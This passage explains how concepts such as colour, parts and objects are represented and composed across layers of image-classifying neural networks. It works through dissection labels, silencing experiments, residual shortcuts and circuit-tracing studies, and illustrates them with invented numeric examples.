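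In Swin-Base, a transformer, assigning whole units to a content part or a style part barely separated the two. The style part yielded only 1.1 times as many style matches as the content part. Rotating the layer's coordinates first, so that each new coordinate mixes many units, raised the ratio to 7.2, and a more flexible linear mixture raised it to 16.1. The VGG networks followed the same pattern, but in ResNets the researchers found little style information by any method. So content and style can be easy to separate in a layer even when no single unit belongs to either.

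### Reading colour from units without colour labels

In an invented example, a layer has two units, and the photographs contain only red cars, blue cars, red buses and blue buses, which cover equal areas. A unit counts as active when its value is above 3.

| | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Blue car | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Red bus | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Blue bus | 0 | 4 | 4 |

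Unit A is active on all cars and nothing else, so its IoU for "car" is 1. Its IoU for "red" is one third, because red cars are one of the three groups that are red, a car or both. Dissection therefore labels unit A "car" and, for the same reason, unit B "bus", which gives the layer two object detectors and no colour detectors.

Yet adding the responses of units A and B reveals the colour. The sum is 6 for every red vehicle and 4 for every blue one, so the rule "red if A + B is above 5" is always right. Each unit responds slightly more to red than to blue, but the threshold erases this difference. A filter in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the units before it, so it could recover the colour in the same way.

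Colour is *decodable* from this layer, meaning a simple readout can recover it from the units together. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) also looks for concepts in a layer's activations as a whole, and lets users define a concept with a set of example images instead of choosing one from a fixed list.

However, Hermann and Lampinen found that colour could be decoded even from an untrained AlexNet. Similarly, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report that a simple property of the input could be decoded with at least 98% accuracy from a small, untrained network without convolutions. Successfully decoding colour from a network therefore does not show that the network has learned to represent colour or that it uses colour for anything.

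### How strongly late layers represent colour

A stricter measure is how much of a layer's activity depends on colour. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on artificial images to name an object's colour, texture and shape all at once. They calculated what share of the variation in a layer's activations each property could predict. Two properties can be equally easy to decode and still differ greatly on this measure.

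In convolutional networks without shortcuts, the last convolutional stage represented colour much more strongly than shape, but the difference was smaller in the layer just before the output. ResNets, which have shortcuts, strongly favoured shape, although they too had learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

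These networks were required to report colour, which networks trained on ImageNet are not, so the experiment cannot show how strongly AlexNet's conv5 represents colour. It does show that much of a late layer's activity can represent a simple property when the task requires it, and that the share depends on the network's design and on details of the images.

Testing ImageNet-trained networks on grey images gives a rough idea of how much colour matters to their answers. The basic ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues lost 8% of its accuracy on grey versions of photographs, and the ResNet-50 that Jiang and colleagues tested lost 12%. The image affects the answer only through the late layers, so removing colour must have changed their activations. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar look of grey photographs rather than from missing information. Colour still seems to contribute something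 to these networks' answers, but much less than shape or texture.

The drop from 36 colour units in AlexNet's conv1 to 12 in conv5 means only that fewer units have a colour as the best description of where they respond most strongly. Colour may still make one car unit respond differently from another, and later layers can use that difference.

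## Whether late detectors are built from early ones

The order of concept types suggests an account of how a network recognises things: it assembles objects from parts, and parts from textures and edges. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, call it "well established" that networks build concepts hierarchically, although they add that little is known about what the hierarchy looks like. The argument usually runs like this:

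1. Units for simple concepts, such as colours and textures, are most common in early layers.
2. Units for complex concepts, such as objects, are most common in late layers.
3. Each layer computes its response from the layer before it.
4. Therefore late object units compute their response from part units, and part units from units for textures and edges.

The first two premises hold for most networks trained to classify images, and the third is true by design in AlexNet and VGG-16. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because labels don't show which earlier units a late unit depends on. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 weights, and any of them could matter.

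The counts for the Places AlexNet contain an apparent counterexample. Conv3 has 109 interpretable object units, but conv2, its only input, has no interpretable part units. Some of those 109 units detect things like grass, which has no obvious parts, and some of the 130 conv2 units that nobody could describe may respond to parts. Still, most object units in conv3 are probably not built from anything a person would call a part detector.

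### Two networks with the same labels

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, each have a layer with a wheel unit, a window unit, a texture unit labelled "chequered" and a unit that nobody can label. The next layer in each has a car unit. In network A, the car unit adds up the wheel and window units. In network B, it instead adds up the other two, which respond to radiator grilles and to something about glossy paint. The table shows invented responses from these units to one photograph of a car.

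| Earlier unit | Activation | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Window | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chequered | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No label | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Response of the car unit | | 7 | 7 |

If the two sums also agree on other photographs, dissection gives both networks the same labels and the same counts in every layer, even though only network A builds its car detector from parts. Network B also has wheel and window units, but it may use them for something else, such as telling buses from trains.

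The weights are the most direct evidence of whether late detectors are built from early ones. Before rectification, a unit's response is a weighted sum of earlier units' activations plus a constant. An earlier unit that detects wheels, for example, contributes its activation times its weight, so researchers can calculate how much of the total comes from units that detect parts. A large weight alone doesn't show that a later unit relies on an earlier one, because the earlier unit may seldom be active when the later one is.

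Researchers can also *silence* an earlier unit, which means forcing its output to zero, and then measure the later unit's response. Silencing the wheel unit lowers the car unit's response from 7 to 3 in network A and leaves it at 7 in network B. Covering the wheels in the photograph is a weaker test, because the car unit in network B might also lose activity if its unlabelled input responds to the shine of a hubcap.

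The third kind of evidence is a prediction that could fail. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands how a group of units works together should be able to predict the effect of changing the weights. In network A, for example, reversing the sign of the wheel weight should make the car unit respond more strongly to cars whose wheels are hidden.

### Wiring in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues looked for such evidence in InceptionV1. They call a group of linked units, together with the weights between them, a *circuit*, and they present the idea that circuits are understandable as a deliberately speculative claim. Their best-documented case is the curve detectors in block 3b, which get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the block before. The wiring works as follows:

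1. A grid of 5×5 weights links one simple curve detector to one full curve detector. Each weight applies to a different position.
2. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector therefore looks for a matching piece of curve at each point along its own.
3. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the response.
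4. If their orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two curves line up better.
5. Rectification then sets the response to zero if the negative evidence outweighs the positive.

Suppose the grid has five positive weights of 1 along the curve. A matching curve activates the simple detector with strength 2 in all five positions, for a total of 10. A straight line might activate it in only two, for a total of 4. If detectors for the opposite orientation then subtract 5, the final response is zero. The weights for the other orientations follow the same pattern, rotated.

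*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a demanding test of this account, in which the researchers built an artificial network from scratch using the core ideas of the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's weights. Its units responded to drawn curves much like InceptionV1's curve detectors did, across a range of radii and orientations. The wiring they describe is therefore enough to produce curve detectors. InceptionV1 may use additional inputs, since its curve detectors also have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand.

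The curve circuit is good evidence of composition, but only of curves from simpler curves and lines. For objects and parts, the clearest example is a car detector in block 4c. It has positive weights for windows at the top of its filter and for wheels at the bottom, so it resembles the car unit in network A, except that the parts also have to be in the right places.

In the next block, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than devoting another unit to cars. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves units, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. It also makes labels a poor guide to how later detectors are built from earlier ones. Dissection would probably label these units "dog", so a later unit that used their car information would look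 like a car detector built from dog detectors.

A third circuit, which spans four layers, detects dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units then respond to heads facing either way. Some intermediate units respond to a head with a neck, and their weights favour the head only on the correct side of the neck. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have used the simpler method of detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks causes the network to misclassify animals that face right, as expected from the circuit.

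The last step of this circuit joins two views of the same thing rather than assembling parts into a whole. Even a fully traced hierarchy can therefore contain steps that do not fit the usual sequence of edges, textures, parts and objects.

The researchers picked these three circuits as illustrations from a network whose first five layers alone contain 1,056 units. They call their evidence from other networks anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but did not show that the same wiring produces them there.

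Later work also found gaps in the best-studied family of units, the curve detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread over several units and found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) concludes that understanding the whole network needs more work.

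### Parts in late layers

If late units generally assembled objects from parts, we would expect good part detectors just before the layers where objects dominate. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) looked for detectors of 105 parts, such as a horse's leg and a bicycle's wheel, from 16 object classes. It used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with outlined parts.

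They counted each peak in a filter's activation map as a detection of the part. Because a conv5 unit's receptive field is usually much larger than an ear, a regression step then adjusted each detection's position, size and proportions to fit that kind of part. They also searched for the best combination of filters. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when more examples of a part are found with fewer false alarms. The table gives the mean score for the best combinations. For VGG-16, the columns are the last layers of blocks 3, 4 and 5.

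| Network and training | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, locating objects | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, classifying ImageNet | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, classifying scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| VGG-16, locating objects | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, classifying ImageNet | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

In every network, part detectors score highest in the last convolutional layer, although the scores barely change across layers in the scene-trained AlexNet. The best part detectors are therefore in the same layer as the conv5 object units, which cannot take input from them. If objects are composed from parts, the object units could use the slightly weaker part detectors in conv4, or the fully connected layers could combine the parts after conv5. The small early peak of part concepts in the VGG-16 dissection is weak evidence for the first possibility.

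The scores overstate how well the network's filters detect parts. The researchers cropped each photograph to the object before the test, so a part tended to appear in a similar place each time, and the regression step could use this. The best single filter in AlexNet's conv1 scored 43.1 for a cow's torso, although its receptive field is far too small to contain one. Without the regression, the average score for the best single filters in conv5 fell from 19.0 to 6.1.

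Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts reached a score of 30 in conv5 of the AlexNet trained to locate objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set that score as the threshold for detecting a part somewhat reliably. The number rises to 71 if false alarms are ignored and a combination only has to find half of the examples. Large parts such as torsos did best, along with parts important for recognising the object, such as wheels.

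Two annotators also judged all 256 conv5 filters on each class, using the ten strongest responses within that class. On average, 7% of the filters responded consistently to a part, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. Most of the others had no consistent theme. In photographs, one filter responded to the wheels of cars, the legs of cows and the paws of cats. A later unit that used this filter might receive a signal for something like "the thing that touches the ground", which isn't a part of any particular object.

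A study of VGG-16 tested more directly whether a layer represents objects by their parts. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, used a known effect in human vision. People find an object broken at a natural boundary between its parts harder to pick out among intact copies than the same object broken elsewhere. The natural break evidently leaves it looking more like the original. To check for this in a network, they compared each layer's activations for the broken and intact objects and calculated

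part-processing index = (dᵤ − dₙ) / (dᵤ + dₙ)

Here dₙ is the distance between the activations for the intact object and the naturally broken one, and dᵤ is the same distance for the unnatural break. If dₙ is 4 and dᵤ is 6, the index is 2 / 10 = 0.2. A positive value means that the natural break changes the layer's activations less than the unnatural one does, just as people see the natural break as the smaller change.

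The index was positive in the middle layers of VGG-16 but turned negative from about conv4 or conv5 onwards. This drop did not occur in an untrained copy, so training caused it. In a second experiment, Jacob and colleagues used objects without breaks and tried to predict from the parts of two objects how much a layer's activations would differ between them. In most layers, natural parts predicted this difference little or no better than arbitrary pieces. Natural parts had an advantage in some late layers, but it then disappeared, and there was a similar advantage in the untrained network.

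This is some evidence against the view that late layers add up natural parts. A natural break leaves each part intact, so units that detect those parts should still respond, and units that combine them should change relatively little. However, the index describes a whole layer, so a minority of units could follow part boundaries while the others respond strongly to the new edges at the break. The network may also use parts that people would not choose, such as the lower edge of a wheel or a wing together with the tail. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found filters for both among those that mattered most for recognition.

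### What happens when researchers silence units

Silencing experiments show which late units a network uses for its answers. In their 2020 dissection of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues silenced units in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all others. Random guessing would score 50%.

The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing these four of the layer's 512 units cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and silencing the 20 most important cut it to 53.5%. Overall accuracy on all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed, falling from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept those 20 units and silenced the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy.

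The pattern was similar for other scenes. Silencing the 20 most important units for each class left an average accuracy of 53.0%. The network therefore seems to recognize a ski resort by combining detectors for things one would expect to find there, at least in its last stages. But all the silenced units are in the same layer, and the experiment measures only the final answer, so it doesn't show how late units depend on earlier ones. The snow unit could depend on earlier units that detect white, smooth texture or features that have no name.

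Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did a similar experiment on conv5 of AlexNet. For each object class, an average of nine of the 256 filters had a clear effect on the class score when silenced alone. The average score was 69.2 before silencing. Silencing these nine together lowered it by 48.6 points, while silencing all the others lowered it by 28.8. About 40% of the important filters responded to parts, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% of the important filters responded to other consistent things, and 18% to nothing the annotators could identify.

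Parts therefore matter much more to the final answer than you would expect from their numbers, but a large minority of the important filters would look like the unlabelled unit in network B. The conv5 filters were also better at detecting the parts that mattered more for recognition, as measured by blacking out parts in the photographs, with a correlation of 0.65. Size explains some of this, because large parts are easier to detect and blacking them out removes more of the object.

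Image generators allow a different intervention because their later layers turn a unit's activity into something visible. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units in a network that generates pictures of churches, a door appeared in sensible locations, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky. The later layers must therefore combine the door units' activity with information about the surroundings. However, a generator's layers progress from objects to surfaces and edges, so this result does not show how a classifier forms its object units.

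### Shortcuts and repeated refinement

The shortcuts in a ResNet break the premise that each layer reads only the layer before it. As a formula, the activations that leave block ℓ are

f(ℓ+1) = f(ℓ) + g(f(ℓ))

Here f(ℓ) is the set of activations that enters block ℓ, and g is the convolutions inside the block. The first term is the shortcut, which passes a channel's value through unchanged if the convolutions add nothing to it. A late block can therefore receive something an early block computed, unaltered by the blocks between them. In practice, ResNets also rectify the sum and, at a few points, change the number of channels, so values don't always pass through unchanged.

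Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, examined which information takes this route. They extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the output of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A feature here is a direction in the layer's activations, not a single unit. They then measured how well a simple linear readout could recover each feature from earlier layers, and defined its complexity as

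K = 1 − (average information about the feature across the layers)

Suppose a network has four layers, and the information a readout recovers about a feature from each layer is measured from 0 to 1. A feature with a value of 0.9 in every layer has a complexity of 0.1. A feature with values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 averages 0.3, so its complexity is 0.7.

The simplest features included sky, sea, lines and blurred backgrounds. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. This broadly agrees with the progression, even though all the features came from the same late layer. Curves are an exception, because they also counted as complex, while InceptionV1 has good curve detectors in block 3b. The two networks may differ, or the curve features near the end of the ResNet may be more elaborate than those detectors.

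To see how features reach the end of the network, Fel and colleagues compared the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations in both branches of each block. For simple features, the shortcut already carried nearly all the information after the third block, and later blocks changed it little. Complex features built up gradually in both branches. The network can carry information forward through the shortcut, which would explain why information about colour can survive in late layers where few units have colour labels.

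Fel and colleagues measured similarities between activations. They did not remove the shortcut or silence a simple feature to see whether a complex one disappeared. A whisker feature that becomes easier to recover from block to block might depend on line and fur features, but the gradual increase alone does not show which features it depends on.

The formula also suggests a rival to assembly, in which residual blocks repeatedly refine the same estimate. Written out for three blocks, the final activations are

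f(3) = f(0) + g(f(0)) + g(f(1)) + g(f(2))

where each block has its own g. Each term after the first can act as a correction. An early block might provide weak evidence for a dog from brown fur, the next might add evidence from an eye, and a third might subtract some because the outline fits a bear. The channel would stand for much the same thing throughout, only more reliably at the end.

Refinement could produce the same progression of labels as assembly. Dissection might label the same channel "brown" in an early block, when its activity mostly follows colour, and "dog" in a late one. The counts would then include one fewer colour detector and one more object detector, even though no dog unit had combined separate part units. Fel and colleagues' results fit either view, and a network could refine some features while assembling others.

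Training can also move a feature from one layer to another. Fel and colleagues found that complex features tended to emerge later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5. But the features that most influenced the network's output became simpler over time, meaning that readouts could recover them from earlier layers. The depth at which a concept appears therefore depends partly on how much the network relies on it, as well as on how many simpler features it combines.

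### Tracing concepts between layers

Newer methods try to find the links between layers automatically. Kowal and colleagues group image regions with similar activations and treat each group as a concept. To link an early concept to a later one, they calculate whether moving the early activations slightly towards the early concept would bring the later activations closer to the later concept. The strength of the link is the share of image regions for which this is true.

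In VGG-16, the method linked wheels and patches of asphalt to "wheel on the road", and oriented patterns and the colour brown to a green and brown pattern. These links look very much like composition, but a hierarchy of regions would appear even if the network did not use it, because the method works from the top down, dividing each late region into smaller ones for the layer before. The only independent evidence that the smaller pieces contribute is the calculated strengths, which measure how often a small step helps, not how much.

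Kowal and colleagues tested their results against the network's output. Suppressing a concept reduced accuracy faster than changing the activations in a random direction. Concepts with strong paths to the output also tended to come from image regions that scored highly for the class. Neither test involved suppressing the wheel concept in one layer and checking whether "wheel on the road" weakened in the next.

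Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, come closer to that experiment. They silence one unit while the network processes an image and record how much each unit in the next layer loses. A link has to pass two tests: the loss must be unusually large, and the two units must share enough of their most activating images,

overlap = (images in both top sets) / (images in the earlier unit's top set)

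The method then repeats the process from the newly linked units until it finds no more links. Kwon and colleagues checked the resulting circuits by silencing all their units at once. The table shows the average class score over 100 ImageNet images.

| Network | Intact | Without circuit units | Without as many units outside the circuits | Without as many random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
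| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain units that matter for these images, but the search starts from units that are exceptionally active on the image, and silencing very active units should do more damage than silencing random ones. A comparison with equally active units outside the circuits would be fairer. Kwon and colleagues also removed individual links in the last block of ResNet50, strongest first, and the network's performance fell. In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the links appropriate.

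The rules for a link favour some kinds of connection over others. Because two units must share images to be linked, it is easier to link two detectors of the same concept than to link a part detector to a whole-object detector. Many of a wheel unit's best images, for example, may show bicycles or trains instead of cars. The method also ignores any unit that becomes more active after the silencing, so it misses inhibition, which is essential to the curve and dog-head circuits. In ResNets, the shortcut adds each channel to the channel with the same number in the next block, so silencing a channel often lowers the activity of the matching channel even if the convolutions do nothing.

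The published examples show the same tendency. For a photograph of a peacock, one ResNet50 circuit runs from blue tones to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, then to blue patterns on decorative objects. In another network, a unit for red and orange on part of a bird leads to units that cover the entire bird. Both examples look more like one concept being refined than several being combined. But with these rules, the method would probably find such chains even in a network that also builds objects from parts.

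Circuits can also change with the images that researchers use to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing search many times on random subsets of the images and keep only components that nearly all runs agree on. This comes with a guarantee that adding, removing or replacing a few images will not change the decision about those components. If the required agreement is τ and each image has a probability p of being left out of a run, the guarantee covers

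r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes, rounded down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, for example, that is four. For African crocodiles in ImageNet, the stable circuit kept a unit for teeth but not one for birds, which had presumably entered because of particular photographs. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the originals and used up to 41% fewer units.

In these vision experiments, however, Anani and colleagues select units in each layer and do not test the links between them. A stable list that contains teeth, scales and a crocodile's head could therefore come from either network in the thought experiment. Researchers are also extending circuit methods to vision transformers, for example in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026).

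Combining silencing with dissection labels would address the question more directly. In VGG-16, researchers could silence each part unit in conv5_1 and measure which object units in conv5_3 lose activity. If the object units are built from parts, silencing a wheel unit should weaken the car and bus units more than silencing an equally active unit with a colour label or no label. The same comparison between conv2 and conv3 of AlexNet would show what the early object units in conv3 respond to in conv2, where nobody has found part detectors.
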